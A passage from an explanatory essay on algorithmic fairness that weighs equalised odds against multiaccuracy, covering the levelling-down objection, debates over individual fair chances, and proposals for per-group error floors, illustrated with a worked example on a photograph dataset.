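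Supporters of multiaccuracy can reply that removing the comparative complaint is worthless if it helps no one in the worse-served group. This is the *levelling-down objection*, which holds that equality is no improvement when it comes only from making the better-off worse off. According to Temkin, Derek Parfit introduced the name in a 1991 lecture, though opponents of egalitarianism had long held the position. The objection clearly applies to the worked example, where wrong decisions in group A rise from 100 to 300 and nobody in group B gains a correct one.

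A conference abstract from the political science association ECPR lists three egalitarian answers to the levelling down objection: levelling down may be better in one respect without being better overall, equality may be valuable only under certain conditions, and inequality may itself be part of what makes a person's life go worse. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that the usual version of the first answer, which weighs equality against other goods, is inadequate. Even if that answer succeeds, it supports giving gaps between groups some weight but not requiring them to be zero.

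Hardt and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that equalised odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. That incentive helps only if the decision maker can improve the model. A client with 855 photographs and black-box access may only be able to level down, making predictions worse for the group the model serves better.

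Researchers also disagree about whether equal error rates between groups treat individuals fairly. Sune Holm defended parity as an application of John Broome's principle of fairness. Castro and Loi reply in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that the principle requires equal chances for individuals, which parity between groups doesn't provide. In the worked example, people in A whom the model had classified correctly have a 75% chance of a correct decision, while the others in A have a 25% chance. Multiaccuracy doesn't equalise individual chances either.

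Both equalised odds and multiaccuracy also assume the recorded labels are correct, and neither can show why groups differ. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics for group, label and score, so no test that uses only those three quantities can tell them apart. In one, the best score uses a feature that only reveals group membership, while in the other it uses a feature such as income, which directly affects repayment.

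Some researchers combine the two aims by limiting how badly each group can fare. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses "leveling up", which requires some measure to reach a minimum level in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) applies a similar rule to ranking, under which no group's level of objections may rise above its starting point.

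In the worked example, such a floor would prevent the developer from raising A's error above 10%. Equality would then require lowering B's error to 10% or less, but the initial decisions don't contain enough information to do that. The developer would have to accept a gap until better features or data became available. The do-no-harm theorem is a much looser floor, since it allows a group's error to more than triple. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare Multiaccuracy Boost with an equalised-odds method on the same data, so the calculation for PPB only roughly indicates how they would differ in practice.
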